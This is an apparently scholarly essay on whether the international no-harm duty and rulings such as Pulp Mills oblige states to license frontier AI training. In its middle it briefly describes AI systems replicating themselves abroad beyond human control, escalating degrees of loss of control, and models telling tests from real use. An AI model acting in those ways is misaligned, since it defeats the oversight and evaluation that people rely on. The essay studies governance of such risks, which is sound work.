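# Licensing frontier AI training and the international duty to prevent harm

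## The duty to prevent harm and the idea of licensing AI training

International law obliges every state to take care that activities on its territory do not seriously harm other states. Lawyers call this the duty of prevention, or the no-harm rule, and developed it mainly in disputes about pollution, such as fumes from a smelter or waste from a pulp mill. In the 2020s, some lawyers began to apply it to artificial intelligence. During the same period, AI policy researchers proposed licences for the most capable AI models. Under the strictest version, a company would need a public authority's permission before it began to train such a model. Together, these ideas raise the question of whether a country that hosts the companies building these models has a legal duty to other countries to set up a licensing system.

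### What a state owes its neighbours

The duty to prevent harm goes back to the Trail Smelter arbitration of 1941, between the United States and Canada. The tribunal held that no state may let fumes from its territory injure another state, where the consequences are serious and the evidence is clear. In 1949 the International Court of Justice, the principal court of the United Nations, held more broadly in the Corfu Channel case that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states. The Court drew these and later cases together in its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. Advisory opinions are not binding, though Simmons & Simmons' *The ICJ's Climate Change Advisory Opinion* (2025) calls this one authoritative guidance on obligations that already exist. The duty itself is binding because it belongs to customary law, the body of rules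 that grows out of what states do and accept as law. It therefore applies to states whether or not they have signed the relevant treaties, as Chatham House's *The ICJ’s climate ruling* (2025) points out.

The state where the risky activity takes place is called the state of origin. Its neighbours must tolerate harm below the threshold of "significant", according to *Procedure and Substance in International Environmental Law*, an essay from the European Society of International Law. That threshold is not very high. *‘Handle with Care’* (Coco and Dias, 2024), a chapter on due diligence and AI, follows the International Law Commission, the UN body that drafts statements of international law, in defining significant harm as more than detectable but not necessarily serious or substantial. The Commission also counted two kinds of hazard as risks of significant harm: a high probability of significant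 harm and a low probability of disastrous harm. The duty could therefore apply to an unlikely AI accident if the harm would be disastrous.

The state of origin must act with due diligence, which means taking reasonable care in proportion to the risk. In the Court's words, the duty is "one of conduct and not one of result". A dog owner has a similar obligation of conduct to take reasonable care to keep her dog out of the neighbour's garden. If she mends the fence and shuts the gate, she has met that obligation even if a freak storm flattens the fence and the dog gets in, but she has not met it if she leaves the gate open. If the town also requires her to register the dog by 1 January, that is an obligation of result, because she breaches it by missing the deadline, however hard she tried.

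Coco and Dias observe that most duties of diligence are obligations of conduct, but that some rules demand a specific step. Their example is the environmental impact assessment, a study of an activity's likely effects. A state that skips a required assessment cannot defend itself by showing that it was careful in other ways. A general duty of effort can therefore include specific requirements, and anyone who thinks states must license AI training has to show that permission in advance is one of them.

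Besson (2023), in *Due diligence in international law*, writes that the care required of a state depends on its knowledge of the risk, its capacity to act, its control over the source, the degree of risk, the severity of the possible harm, and the vulnerability of those whom the duty protects. A rich state with several leading AI companies on its soil has a high capacity to act and probably a high degree of control. Its knowledge of the risk and the probability of harm are harder to establish. In the climate opinion the Court held that a state fails in due diligence if it disregards plausible indications of a risk, and that scientific uncertainty is no reason to delay. But it set a stringent standard for climate change partly because that risk was "indisputably established", and nobody can yet say the same of the risk that AI systems will escape human control.

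In the Pulp Mills case of 2010, the Court divided the required effort into two parts. A state must adopt "appropriate rules and measures", meaning laws and administrative steps, and it must exercise vigilance, meaning active enforcement and administrative control over public and private operators.

Coco and Dias think the duty to prevent harm extends to software. They concede that some lawyers doubt whether the no-harm rule applies beyond the environment, and that the Commission confined its draft articles to physical effects. But they point out that the rule's origins include disputes over weapons, the treatment of foreigners and hostile propaganda, and they argue that state practice supports covering at least some non-physical harm. In Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally*, staff of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation, write more cautiously that international law "arguably"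 obliges states to exercise care over AI agents that companies develop on their territory. That caution seems right, because the Court's rulings on prevention concern environmental damage and applying them to AI is an inference, though a reasonable one. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) avoids this difficulty by relying on the human right to life. It argues that a state must address threats to life that arise on its territory, even when they would kill people elsewhere, and that AI development can be such a threat.

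It is also unclear when a state breaks the duty. The Court treats the duty as applying once a risk exists, before any harm, and allows that states may be separately responsible for failing to take procedural steps such as notifying other states. Coco and Dias hold that the state of origin breaches the no-harm rule only after harm has occurred and it has failed to compensate the victim. On their reading, a state that let a dangerous model be trained without a permit would not yet have broken that rule, however reckless it had been.

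### How developers make and use a frontier model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability of its time. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines the term more narrowly as a highly capable model that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, such as evading human control. The paper deliberately uses "could" because many of the precautions it proposes apply before anyone knows what a model can do. It acknowledges that this definition is too loose for a statute and suggests, as a first approximation, looking at models trained with a very large amount of computation. A law would turn this into a compute threshold, a number of operations above which a rule applies.

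The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages of AI development. Developers first collect and clean data. The model then learns general patterns from billions or trillions of examples in pre-training, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model. In post-training, developers refine the base model, for instance by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones, and alternate this with tests until the model meets their specifications. A training run is the computation that produces a model or a major new version of it.

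Developers then join the model to other software. Some of that software lets the model plan, use tools and act on a computer with little supervision, and people then call it an agent. Internal deployment is a developer's own use of a model before or without releasing it to the public. External deployment gives customers access, usually through a website or a programming interface. A developer can also release the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, for anyone to download, but cannot recall them afterwards.

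These stages overlap. By the start of 2026, improvements were coming increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when models are used, and less from larger pre-training alone. Developers also keep updating models after release, so a regulator would be wrong to treat development as one long computation followed by a finished product. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the public and policymakers know particularly little about systems that companies use only in-house.

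Autonomous replication occurs when an AI system copies itself to other computers and keeps the copies running without human approval. If those computers are in another country, the state of origin has no power to seize them and the local government has no power over the developer, so the copies become an international issue.

Replication is one way people might lose control of an AI system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "loss of control" only for scenarios in which systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. The report's assessment, now a year old and based on evidence published before December 2025, was that systems at the time lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in relevant ones, such as autonomous operation. It also found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, which makes test results less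 reassuring.

Others use "loss of control" more broadly. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, draws on a review of 130 works and distinguishes three degrees. "Deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control ends in human extinction. The playbook bases the upper limit of deviation on the level of economic damage that US agencies treat as a national event. That limit is well above what international lawyers mean by "significant" harm, so even an incident in the mildest class might engage the duty of prevention if the damage fell abroad.

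According to a Just Security article, the law does not directly attribute what an AI agent does to any state, and states are usually responsible for harms that they could have foreseen. The duty of prevention avoids the attribution problem because it concerns the state's own conduct, including what it did or failed to do about the company that built an escaped system. Foreseeability still limits the duty, since a state does not breach it by failing to prevent a harm that no careful government could have foreseen.

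### From publication to permission

Governments have several ways to control an AI developer. Anderljung and colleagues, a large group from AI companies, universities and policy institutes, wanted registration and reporting so that regulators would know what developers were doing. To enforce compliance, they considered a supervisory authority with power to punish violations, or licences for "the deployment and potentially the development" of frontier models. They were more certain about licensing release than training, and they warned against both stifling innovation and moving too slowly. The table adds the options between these, ordered from the weakest control to the strongest.

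| Control | What the developer must do | What the government can now do |
|---|---|---|
| Publication duty | Publish documents such as a safety policy or test results | Read what the developer has written, along with everyone else |
| Registration | Enter itself or its models on an official list | Know whom it has to supervise |
| Notification | Report set events, such as a planned training run or a dangerous test result | Learn of a particular event in time to react |
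| Audit | Open its records and models to officials or approved outsiders | Check the developer's account instead of trusting it |
| Power to stop | Halt on the authority's order | Act on what it has found |
| Licence to release | Wait for permission before offering the model to others | Keep a model off the market without first proving a fault |
| Licence to train | Wait for permission before the training run | Refuse or set conditions before the model exists, and so before internal deployment |

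Some proposals give the audit to an independent verification organization, a private body that the government licenses to audit or test AI developers.

The last two rows are forms of prior authorization, a rule that an activity may not begin until a public authority has permitted it. A licence is a prior authorization with conditions, and the authority can refuse, suspend or revoke it. The largest step in the table is from a power to stop to a licence, which changes what happens when the authority does nothing. If a short-staffed office leaves a file unread for three months, the developer can carry on under a power to stop but must wait under a licence.

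Controls on frontier AI differ in timing as well as strength. A duty to announce a training run is weak, but it takes effect before the run begins. A licence requirement for release is stronger, but it may take effect only after the developer has used the model internally for months. A law can also combine controls. If it required ninety days' notice of every large training run and let the authority forbid the run within that time, it would differ from a licensing law only in treating the authority's silence as consent.

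### Three claims about the duty

People who say that international law supports licensing may mean any of three things:

1. The duty of prevention requires a licence to train. A state of origin that lets a frontier training run start without one has failed in due diligence, whatever else it does.
2. The duty requires some control in advance, and a licence is one form that this control can take.
3. A licence would be enough to satisfy the duty, but the duty does not require one.

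The claim that states must license training is by far the hardest to establish. Due diligence normally leaves a state to choose its means, so a single alternative that protected other states equally well would defeat the claim. Luo (2026) proposes a possible alternative. States would put due diligence into practice, where it applies, by regulating, in proportion to the risk, companies that rent out computing power. These companies can identify their customers, keep records, monitor certain uses and, in defined cases, restrict access, so a state could in principle block a dangerous training run without licensing any AI developer. However, some developers train on their own machines, and regulating rental companies would not cover them.

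The claim about control in advance is less demanding. It depends on whether a careful government could reasonably wait and punish afterwards, and the argument against waiting is strongest where nobody can undo the harm, as with released weights or copies running abroad. The claim does not settle whether control must come before training, internal deployment or release. The ninety-day law would satisfy it by applying control before training.

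Even if the duty to prevent harm calls for control in advance, requiring a licence may not be enough to meet it. In its climate opinion, the Court held that a state does not comply with the Paris Agreement merely by drawing up and submitting the required national climate plan, because the plan's content also matters. Similarly, a licensing office that approved every application to train a frontier model and never reviewed any of them again would probably provide little control.

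## What the Pulp Mills judgment requires of a state

Uruguay already licensed factories when the Pulp Mills dispute began, and it issued permits for both mills that Argentina objected to. The case was therefore about how a state gives permission and what it must do afterwards. The International Court of Justice did not need to decide whether a state may let a hazardous activity begin without a permit, which limits what the judgment can prove about licences.

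### Two mills on a shared river

The River Uruguay forms part of the border between Argentina and Uruguay. The two countries agreed in a 1975 treaty, the Statute of the River Uruguay, to manage it through a joint commission called CARU. The International Court of Justice's *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010) sets out the treaty's timetable. A country planning works that might affect the river had to inform CARU, which had 30 days to judge whether the plan might significantly damage the other country. If CARU thought so, or could not decide, the planning country had to notify its neighbour and supply enough technical data to assess the effects. The neighbour then had 180 days to respond. If it did not object or did not answer, the work could go ahead. If it objected, the two countries had another 180 days to negotiate before either could go to the Court.

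The Spanish company ENCE was the first to apply, in July 2002. CARU asked Uruguay twice for the project's environmental impact assessment and received only a summary written for the public. Uruguay granted the initial environmental permit on 9 October 2003 and sent Argentina the assessment later that month. In March 2004 the Finnish company Botnia applied to build a second mill, called Orion. *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (Payne, 2010) describes it as one of the largest pulp mills in the world. Uruguay granted Botnia's initial permit in February 2005 without having sent CARU any documents about the mill. It then issued further permits for clearing the site, building a port, laying foundations and drawing water from the river. The last permit allowed the mill to start up, and it began operating on 9 November 2007, after ENCE had abandoned its own site.

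Argentina sued in May 2006, arguing that Uruguay had authorized the mills without following the treaty's steps and that the mills threatened the river. According to the International Court of Justice's overview of *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)*, the judges refused Argentina's request to halt construction until they had ruled. In January 2007 they also refused Uruguay's request to order Argentina to take reasonable steps to end its citizens' blockade of a bridge between the two countries.

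In its judgment of April 2010, the Court found by thirteen votes to one that Uruguay had breached its procedural duties to inform CARU, notify Argentina and negotiate. By eleven votes to three, it found that Uruguay had not breached its substantive duties to protect the river.

The Court rejected most of Uruguay's procedural defences, although it agreed that drawing river water for the mill needed no separate referral to CARU. It held that the state itself had to inform CARU of the plans, so Uruguay could not rely on the companies having done so. Nor could Uruguay rely on its own legislation, which it said allowed it to issue the initial permits before sending Argentina the assessments, because a state cannot use domestic law to excuse the breach of a treaty. The Court also rejected Uruguay's claim that the early construction was merely preparatory, because the foundations were part of the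 mill.

The Court held that Uruguay had to inform CARU after the permitting authority received an application and before it granted the initial permit. While the treaty procedure was running, Uruguay could not build the mills or authorize anyone else to build them. But the negotiations failed on 3 February 2006, and from that date Uruguay was free to proceed at its own risk. Argentina had argued that construction must wait until the Court ruled. Uruguay called this a veto, and cited the International Law Commission's 2001 articles, under which a state may still authorize an activity after failed consultations if it takes its neighbour's interests into account. The Court found no such ban on construction in the treaty. Argentina could therefore examine the plans and object before Uruguay gave permission, but could not refuse permission itself.

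### The formula, phrase by phrase

The formula about rules and vigilance comes from paragraph 197 of the judgment, where the Court interpreted Article 41 of the 1975 treaty. That article obliges each country to prevent pollution of the river by prescribing appropriate rules and adopting appropriate measures. The published English translation had left out the words "adopting appropriate", and the Court restored them from the Spanish original. The correction makes clear that a country must act as well as legislate.

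The duty applies to "all activities which take place under the jurisdiction and control of each party", so it covered the Orion mill even though the mill's owner, Botnia, was a private company with a foreign parent. Uruguay had to take care over what Botnia did, but it did not have to guarantee that Botnia would never cause pollution.

"Appropriate rules and measures" are rules and measures in the state's own legal system. Under the treaty, they had to comply with binding international agreements and take account of the guidelines of international technical bodies. The International Court of Justice found Uruguay's measures on industrial discharges in a general decree on water quality and in the conditions the environment ministry had attached to Orion's permit. It also noted that the Argentine province on the opposite bank regulated industrial discharges by decree. Either a general regulation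 or a licence with conditions can therefore count towards the first half of the formula, and the Court did not rank one above the other.

A state must also show "a certain level of vigilance" in enforcing its rules. Even if the rules are good, the state is responsible if it fails to take all appropriate measures to enforce them against an operator. The Court did not say how much enforcement is enough, and it set no number of inspections or minimum penalty. Elsewhere in the judgment, it repeated the reason it had given for vigilance in a 1997 case between Hungary and Slovakia, which is that environmental damage is often irreversible and paying for it afterwards is a limited remedy. On that reasoning, a state needs to be more vigilant where damage is harder to undo.

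The state must also exercise "administrative control applicable to public and private operators", and the Court gave monitoring their activities as an example. Officials must therefore supervise operators while they work, and a right to sue after an accident would not meet this requirement. These duties exist "to safeguard the rights of the other party", so a state would fall short if its rules protected only its own residents.

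Paragraph 197 interprets a treaty between two countries. Paragraph 101 applies more widely, because it concerns the customary duty of prevention, which the Court traced to the care that every state owes in managing its own territory. The Court held that a state must "use all the means at its disposal" to avoid activities that significantly damage another state's environment. Someone who thinks licences are compulsory could rely heavily on those words, since any functioning government can pass a licensing law, which makes licensing a means at its disposal.

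I doubt the words can carry so much.

The Court did not apply the Pulp Mills wording literally, which would have obliged Uruguay to use every control it could devise, including a ban, however useful the activity. It accepted that the treaty called for a balance between economic use of the river and its protection, and it let the mill stand. In its 2025 climate opinion, the Court set beside the Pulp Mills wording a milder phrase from its 2007 judgment on genocide, which requires states to employ "all means reasonably available to them". The Court also quoted the core of paragraph 197 of Pulp Mills to explain the customary duty, so the formula now applies well beyond the river and treaty in that case.

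### Assessment before the project, monitoring after it

The judgment's most definite requirement is in paragraph 204, where the International Court of Justice held that general international law may now require an environmental impact assessment when a proposed industrial activity may do significant harm across a border, particularly to a shared resource. The court added that a state planning works liable to affect the river does not exercise due diligence if it skips the assessment.

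In paragraph 205, the Court left most of the details to each state, which decides what an assessment must contain, either in its legislation or when authorizing the project. The content must suit the nature and size of the project and its likely effects, and the state must use due diligence in carrying out the assessment. However, the Court required that the assessment come before the project and that, once operations have started, the state monitor their effects continuously, where necessary for as long as the project lasts.

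The Court applied these requirements leniently. Argentina complained that Uruguay had not considered other locations for the mill, but the Court found that Botnia had evaluated four sites and had reasons for rejecting three, such as too little water in the dry season. Argentina also argued that international law required Uruguay to consult the people whom the mill might affect. The Court found no such obligation in the documents Argentina cited, and found that Uruguay had in any case consulted people on both banks. It also held that Uruguay must keep monitoring Orion and make sure that Botnia obeyed both Uruguayan law and CARU's standards.

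Neither paragraph 197 nor paragraph 204 requires a licence. Paragraph 205 mentions an authorization process only as one of two places where a state may settle the content of an assessment. The ban on authorizing the mills during negotiations makes sense only if a government can withhold a permit, but that ban came from the 1975 treaty, and both countries took the need for a permit for granted.

There is a practical argument for reading more into the judgment. If an assessment must come before the project, somebody has to be able to stop the project until the assessment is done, and a permit is the obvious way to do that. But a law could instead make it an offence to start work without first completing and filing an assessment, without requiring an official to approve it. Under such a law, a company could file an alarming assessment and start building immediately, unless the authority also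 had the power to stop it.

### When a state breaches the duty

A state can breach its procedural duties without causing harm. For example, ENCE never built its mill on the planned site, so the mill discharged nothing into the river, yet the Court found that Uruguay had breached the treaty by permitting the mill before informing CARU.

Argentina argued that a breach of a procedural duty was automatically a breach of a substantive one. The International Court of Justice accepted that the two kinds of duty were linked, since informing and consulting a neighbour helps to prevent damage, but held that a state must answer for each separately. This makes sense because notification allows a neighbour to examine a plan and propose changes while the plan can still change. A government that issues the permit first takes away that opportunity, even if the water is clean several years later.

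Whether a state can breach the substantive duty without causing harm is less certain. Coco and Dias think that a breach of the no-harm rule requires both harm and a failure to compensate. Pulp Mills fits badly with that view. In paragraph 197 the Court wrote that a state would be responsible if it had failed to act diligently in enforcing its rules, and did not mention damage. When it cleared Uruguay of a substantive breach, it treated lack of diligence and harmful discharges as alternatives, and found no conclusive evidence of either. It also said that a state without an assessment has not exercised due diligence, which again suggests that a breach does not require harm. Still, the Court was interpreting a treaty, and because it found neither a lack of diligence nor harm, it did not have to decide whether a lack of diligence alone is a breach.

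A state that asserts a fact must also prove it. Argentina argued that a precautionary approach should instead oblige Uruguay to show that the Orion mill was safe. The Court kept to the ordinary rule, although it expected Uruguay to help by providing evidence in its possession. The burden was hard to meet for dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals. Argentina relied on one fish with elevated levels, from a migratory species, in a river with many other factories, and the Court found no clear evidence linking the increase to the mill.

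CARU's limits on water pollution also helped Uruguay. The Court judged Orion's discharges against those limits and could not find a violation because Argentina had not shown that the discharges exceeded them. When states have agreed on numerical limits, complying with them is a fairly safe way for a government to show that it took care; otherwise, both sides have to argue about what was reasonable.

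The consequences for Uruguay were mild. The Court held that declaring the procedural breach was sufficient satisfaction for Argentina. It refused to order Uruguay to dismantle the mill, because Uruguay had been free to build once the negotiations failed and had breached no substantive duty. It also refused compensation, and saw no reason to demand a guarantee that Uruguay would follow the procedure in future, since courts presume that states act in good faith. A government that cared only about penalties might conclude that it had little to lose by skipping the procedure.

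### The dissent on scientific evidence

Two judges agreed with the Court that Uruguay had breached its procedural duties but voted against its finding that Uruguay had not breached its substantive ones. *Joint Dissenting Opinion of Judges Al-Khasawneh and Simma* (2010) argues that the Court handled the evidence so poorly that nobody could tell whether the Orion mill had polluted the river.

Each country had submitted a large amount of scientific material, and the experts disagreed even about how the river flowed. Argentina had used a three-dimensional model and Botnia a two-dimensional one. The majority saw no need to examine in detail which model was better. The dissenters thought judges could not answer this sort of question without help, and that the Court had required Argentina to prove claims that the judges could not fully understand.

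The Court could have appointed its own experts under its Statute, as it did in the Corfu Channel case, when it asked three naval experts what Albania could have seen from its coast. It could also have asked the parties to bring experts for questioning. Instead, some of the scientists appeared as members of the two countries' legal teams, which shielded them from cross-examination. The majority itself said that expert witnesses would have been more useful. Al-Khasawneh and Simma pointed to World Trade Organization panels, which usually consult three to six experts and let the parties comment on their reports. They also criticized the Court's past use of experts whose names and advice it never disclosed to the parties.

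The dissenters' second complaint was that the majority mostly asked whether the mill had done damage since 2007. They argued that the treaty brought the Court in when two countries disagreed about a planned project, so that it could assess the risks before construction. They also thought that a procedural breach should count as an important sign of a substantive one, because the substantive duties are so general. They noted that if Uruguay had followed the required procedure, the two countries might have found a better site.

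The criticism of the Court's methods had some support beyond the dissent. Yusuf (2010), who voted with the majority on both findings, also regretted that the Court had not used its power to obtain an expert opinion. Later, Völkerrechtsblog's *On the science coloured glasses of the ICJ* contrasted the majority's avoidance of science in Pulp Mills with its central role in the climate opinion. The comparison is a little unfair to the judges of 2010, who had two opposing teams of experts before them. In the climate proceedings, the Court could rely on reports from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, which it treated as the best available science. A future case about a risk on which specialists disagree would be more like Pulp Mills, and the dissenters' complaints would apply to it directly.

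### How later rulings developed the standard

Later rulings have kept the Pulp Mills formula and clarified how much care it requires. In 2011 the Seabed Disputes Chamber, part of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, advised that the standard of due diligence rises with the risk of the activity and changes as knowledge improves. Measures that were once careful enough can therefore become inadequate even if the law stays the same. In 2015, in joined cases between Costa Rica and Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice held that whether a project poses a risk of significant harm depends on the environment around it.

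In its 2024 climate opinion, the law of the sea tribunal said that a government judging such a risk should consider both how probable or foreseeable the harm is and how severe it would be. The government should also consider the combined effect of activities, because several that seem harmless separately may do significant damage together.

The International Court of Justice adopted both points in its climate opinion of July 2025, which was only its fifth unanimous advisory opinion, according to the American Society of International Law. According to the text circulated by the United Nations, states must meet a stricter standard of conduct as possible harm becomes more probable and more serious. They must also take account of the possible long-term risks of present activities.

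In the climate proceedings, the Court held that the duty of prevention extends to global environmental concerns, rejecting some governments' argument that it covers only direct harm from one country to another, such as smoke drifting over a border. It also held that the combined acts of states and private actors can create a risk of significant harm even when nobody can work out each state's share of responsibility. Freshfields' *ICJ issues landmark Advisory Opinion on States’ legal obligations*, a law firm's summary, concludes that states' obligations to protect the climate include regulating private actors. Pulp Mills had already required states to control private operators, but that case involved a single mill at a known location.

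The Court's stringent standard for climate change includes "a heightened degree of vigilance and prevention". The Court tied those words to a danger that was universal, urgent and scientifically established, so they should not be extended to every serious risk. The more general rule that greater risk demands greater care is not restricted in this way. In summarizing due diligence, the Court listed appropriate and, if necessary, precautionary measures, attention to science and international standards, risk assessment, and notification and consultation where appropriate, but it did not list a licence.

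## Where international law already requires permission in advance

Article 6 of the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001) obliges a state of origin to require its own permission, very like a licence, before a risky activity begins. States have never turned the articles into a treaty, but they have agreed in separate treaties to require permission for running nuclear power plants, conducting private activities in space and dumping waste at sea. Lawyers can draw opposite conclusions from those treaties about what the general duty of prevention requires.

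### Which activities the 2001 articles cover

Article 1 applies to activities that international law allows but that risk significant harm in another state. The Commission judges risk objectively, by the danger a properly informed observer would have seen, even if the operator missed it. An activity can also come under the articles after it has begun. The Commission gives the example of a safe reservoir that an earthquake makes dangerous.

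The Commission considered adding a list of hazardous activities and decided against it. It thought that new technology would soon make such a list outdated, and that the danger usually depends on how and where people carry out an activity. It made a partial exception for some "ultrahazardous" activities, which rarely cause an accident but could cause a grave one. States had already made special rules for most of these, for example in nuclear energy and outer space.

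Article 1 also requires that the activity cause harm through its "physical consequences". The Commission added this limit to keep the subject manageable and to exclude the effects of monetary and social policy. The articles therefore do not cover a rise in interest rates that bankrupts exporters in a neighbouring country. The activity must have a physical quality, and the harm must result from that quality. A weapons depot meets this test because its explosives may blow up by accident, but the chance that someone will use the weapons in a war does not count. It is not obvious that training an AI model would meet this test.

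Article 3 sets out the general duty of a state to take "all appropriate measures" to prevent significant harm abroad or, if it cannot, to reduce the risk as far as possible. The commentary describes the standard as the care expected of a good government, one that has a legal system and enough resources to control and monitor dangerous activities. Ultrahazardous activities require much more care in designing policies and more vigour in enforcing them. A state must also keep looking for activities that carry a risk, and it cannot plead that its existing laws gave it no power to act. On that last point, the Commission cited the 1872 Alabama arbitration over Confederate warships built in British yards during the American Civil War. The tribunal criticized Britain for overlooking a neutral state's obligation to amend inadequate laws.

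Article 5 requires states to take the necessary legislative, administrative or other action, including monitoring, but lets them decide what is necessary and appropriate. Where a private company runs the activity, the state need only set up a suitable regulatory framework and apply it. Under Article 5 alone, a state could rely on reporting duties, inspections and fines, but Article 6 removes some of that choice.

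### What Article 6 requires

The International Law Commission used "authorization" to mean permission from government authorities to conduct an activity, in whatever form the state prefers. An operator needs it for any activity the articles cover, for any major change to one, and for a change that would turn a harmless activity into a risky one. A change is major if it may increase the risk or alter the risk's nature or scope. The Commission's examples include adding production capacity, using new technology on a large scale and re-routing an airport runway. A factory that already has a permit may therefore need another before it expands.

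The requirement also applies to activities already under way when the state introduced it, and the state must review any permits it has issued for them. The Commission thought it might be unreasonable to demand immediate compliance, so operators may have a suitable period to comply. The state decides whether the activity must stop in the meantime. If it then refuses permission, the Commission assumes the state will shut the activity down.

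If an operator breaks the terms of its authorization under Article 6, the state must take appropriate action, which can include ending the authorization and banning the activity altogether. The operator does not lose the authorization automatically. Because the authorization can carry terms and the state can withdraw it, it is close to a licence. An approval that officials had no power to revisit would not be enough.

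Under Article 7, the decision must rest on an assessment of the harm the activity could do in other states. The operator usually carries out the assessment under the state's guidelines, but the Commission presumed that the state would appoint an authority, governmental or not, to evaluate the assessment, and would accept responsibility for that authority's conclusions. If the assessment shows a risk of significant harm, Article 8 obliges the state to notify the countries likely to suffer it and to wait up to six months for their response before deciding.

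The commentary calls prior authorization a "fundamental principle" but justifies it only briefly. A state that has to authorize risky activities must find out whether any are taking place and take an active part in regulating them. The commentary's introduction adds that compensation often cannot restore what an accident has destroyed. These are good reasons for control in advance, but they don't show that it must take the form of permission. The state could also learn of the activities through registration, and could act before any damage if it had the power to stop them.

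The legal support for Article 6 is even weaker. The Commission cited the Trail Smelter and Corfu Channel cases, but the smelter was already running, and Corfu Channel concerned a state's failure to warn ships of mines in its waters. The judges did not have to decide in either case whether a state must require permits, and the Commission claims only that Article 6 is "compatible" with the Trail Smelter ruling. The Commission had much more support for Article 7. To show that states require impact assessments, it could cite the Rio Declaration of 1992, ten treaties and legislation in about 70 developing countries.

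### What legal weight the articles have

The International Law Commission drafted the articles as a treaty, so they open with the words "The States Parties". According to Pemmaraju's *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2023), the UN General Assembly only took note of them. The Commission's *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities* reports that by 2015 states had concluded no UN treaty based on them. In its 2022 resolution, *Consideration of prevention of transboundary harm from hazardous activities*, the Assembly again commended the articles to governments "without prejudice to any future action", invited comments on a possible convention, and put the subject on the provisional agenda of its 82nd session, which opens in 2027.

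Governments disagree about whether to make the articles binding. The United Nations' *Sixth Committee Speakers Remain Undecided about Best Use of Draft Texts* summarizes an October 2022 debate in the Assembly's legal committee. Egypt and Mexico wanted binding rules, while New Zealand, speaking also for Australia and Canada, preferred to keep the articles as authoritative guidance. Sierra Leone complained about the committee's reputation as a graveyard for the Commission's work. Speaking for the United States, Bigge (2022) called the articles "non-binding standards to guide the conduct and practice of states" in *U.S. Remarks at a Meeting of the Sixth Committee*. Several leading AI companies are based in the United States, so anyone who argues that Article 6 already binds states will have to overcome that government's stated position.

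An article can still bind states if it sets out a rule that customary law already contains. Article 3 very probably does, because the Court has recognized the duty of prevention as custom. The evidence that Article 6 does is weaker. In the United Nations press summary of the debate, Micronesia's delegate described impact assessment as a customary requirement, but no delegate said the same of permission. That summary is weak evidence, but the Commission's own commentary supports the same conclusion. It describes what happens to existing activities "once a State adopts these articles", which suggests that the obligation to require permission would begin only then.

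### Treaties that require permission

The clearest requirement is in the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994), which covers civil nuclear power plants on land. Under Article 7, each state that has joined the convention must have a licensing system and prohibit anyone from operating a plant without a licence. It must also inspect plants and enforce the terms of their licences, with powers to suspend, modify and revoke licences.

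The convention also regulates the licensing decision. It requires safety assessments before construction and commissioning and throughout the plant's life. The first permission to operate must be based on a safety analysis and a commissioning programme that together show that the plant as built meets the design and safety requirements. Article 8 requires states to have a regulator with enough legal authority, skill, money and staff, and to separate its work effectively from that of any body that promotes nuclear energy.

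The convention's rules were looser for plants that already existed when a state joined. The state had to review those plants as soon as possible and make all reasonably practicable improvements. If a plant could not reach the necessary standard, the state had to plan its closure, but could consider energy supply and economic effects when choosing the date. The consequences for governments that fall short are also mild. Each member reports on its measures at meetings held at most three years apart, and members who disagree about the convention must consult one another.

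The 1967 Outer Space Treaty is much less detailed. Article VI requires "authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party" for private activities in space, such as a company operating a satellite. But the treaty sets no criteria for authorization and does not require a safety assessment or a specialized regulator. Article IX does require a state to consult other states before an activity that it has reason to believe could harmfully interfere with theirs.

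Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty requires companies to get permission even for harmless satellites, probably because the same article makes each state internationally responsible for its private space activities as well as its official ones. Article VII adds liability for damage caused by objects that a state launches, or that anyone launches from its territory. Under the duty of prevention, by contrast, a state is responsible only for its own lack of care. A state that must answer for whatever a company does in orbit has good reason to approve it first, so Article VI may reflect that unusual responsibility more than any general view of dangerous technology.

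The London Protocol of 1996, on dumping waste at sea, is the strictest. According to the IEA Database's *London Dumping Protocol* (1996), states must prohibit all dumping except for seven listed kinds of material, such as dredged material, fish waste and old ships, and each of those needs a permit. The protocol defines a permit as "permission granted in advance". An earlier convention, from 1972, banned only listed substances and required permits for the rest.

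An annex to the protocol requires officials to refuse a permit if there are appropriate ways to reuse, recycle or treat the waste without undue risk or disproportionate cost. If the applicant cannot describe the waste well enough for anyone to assess its effects, nobody may dump it. Missing information therefore counts against the applicant, whereas in Pulp Mills it counted against Argentina, the country that feared the harm.

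A dumping permit must specify the material, the place, the method, and the monitoring and reporting requirements. Officials should review it regularly. The state must keep records, monitor the condition of the sea and report every year to the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency. It must also prevent, and if necessary punish, illegal dumping by ships that fly its flag or load the waste in its territory. In an emergency that threatens health, safety or the sea, it may permit dumping that the protocol otherwise bans, but only if no other solution is feasible and it has first consulted the countries likely to be affected.

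### Two inferences from the treaties

These treaties span almost thirty years and cover very different subjects, yet each obliges states to require permission. One inference is that due diligence now normally requires licensing for very dangerous activities. If so, a state that had signed none of these treaties would still fail in its duty by letting a company start up a reactor without approval. The other inference is that states write licensing into treaties because the general duty does not include it. In that case, the same state could control the reactor by other means.

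A treaty clause requiring a licence does not prove that the general duty to prevent harm requires none. The argument that such a clause would otherwise be unnecessary would also have ruled out a general duty to assess environmental impacts. Many treaties required these assessments before 2010, when the International Court of Justice held in Pulp Mills that general international law may require them too. A treaty clause can thus be a step towards a general rule. States also repeat existing duties in treaties to add details, such as who regulates and what an operator must show.

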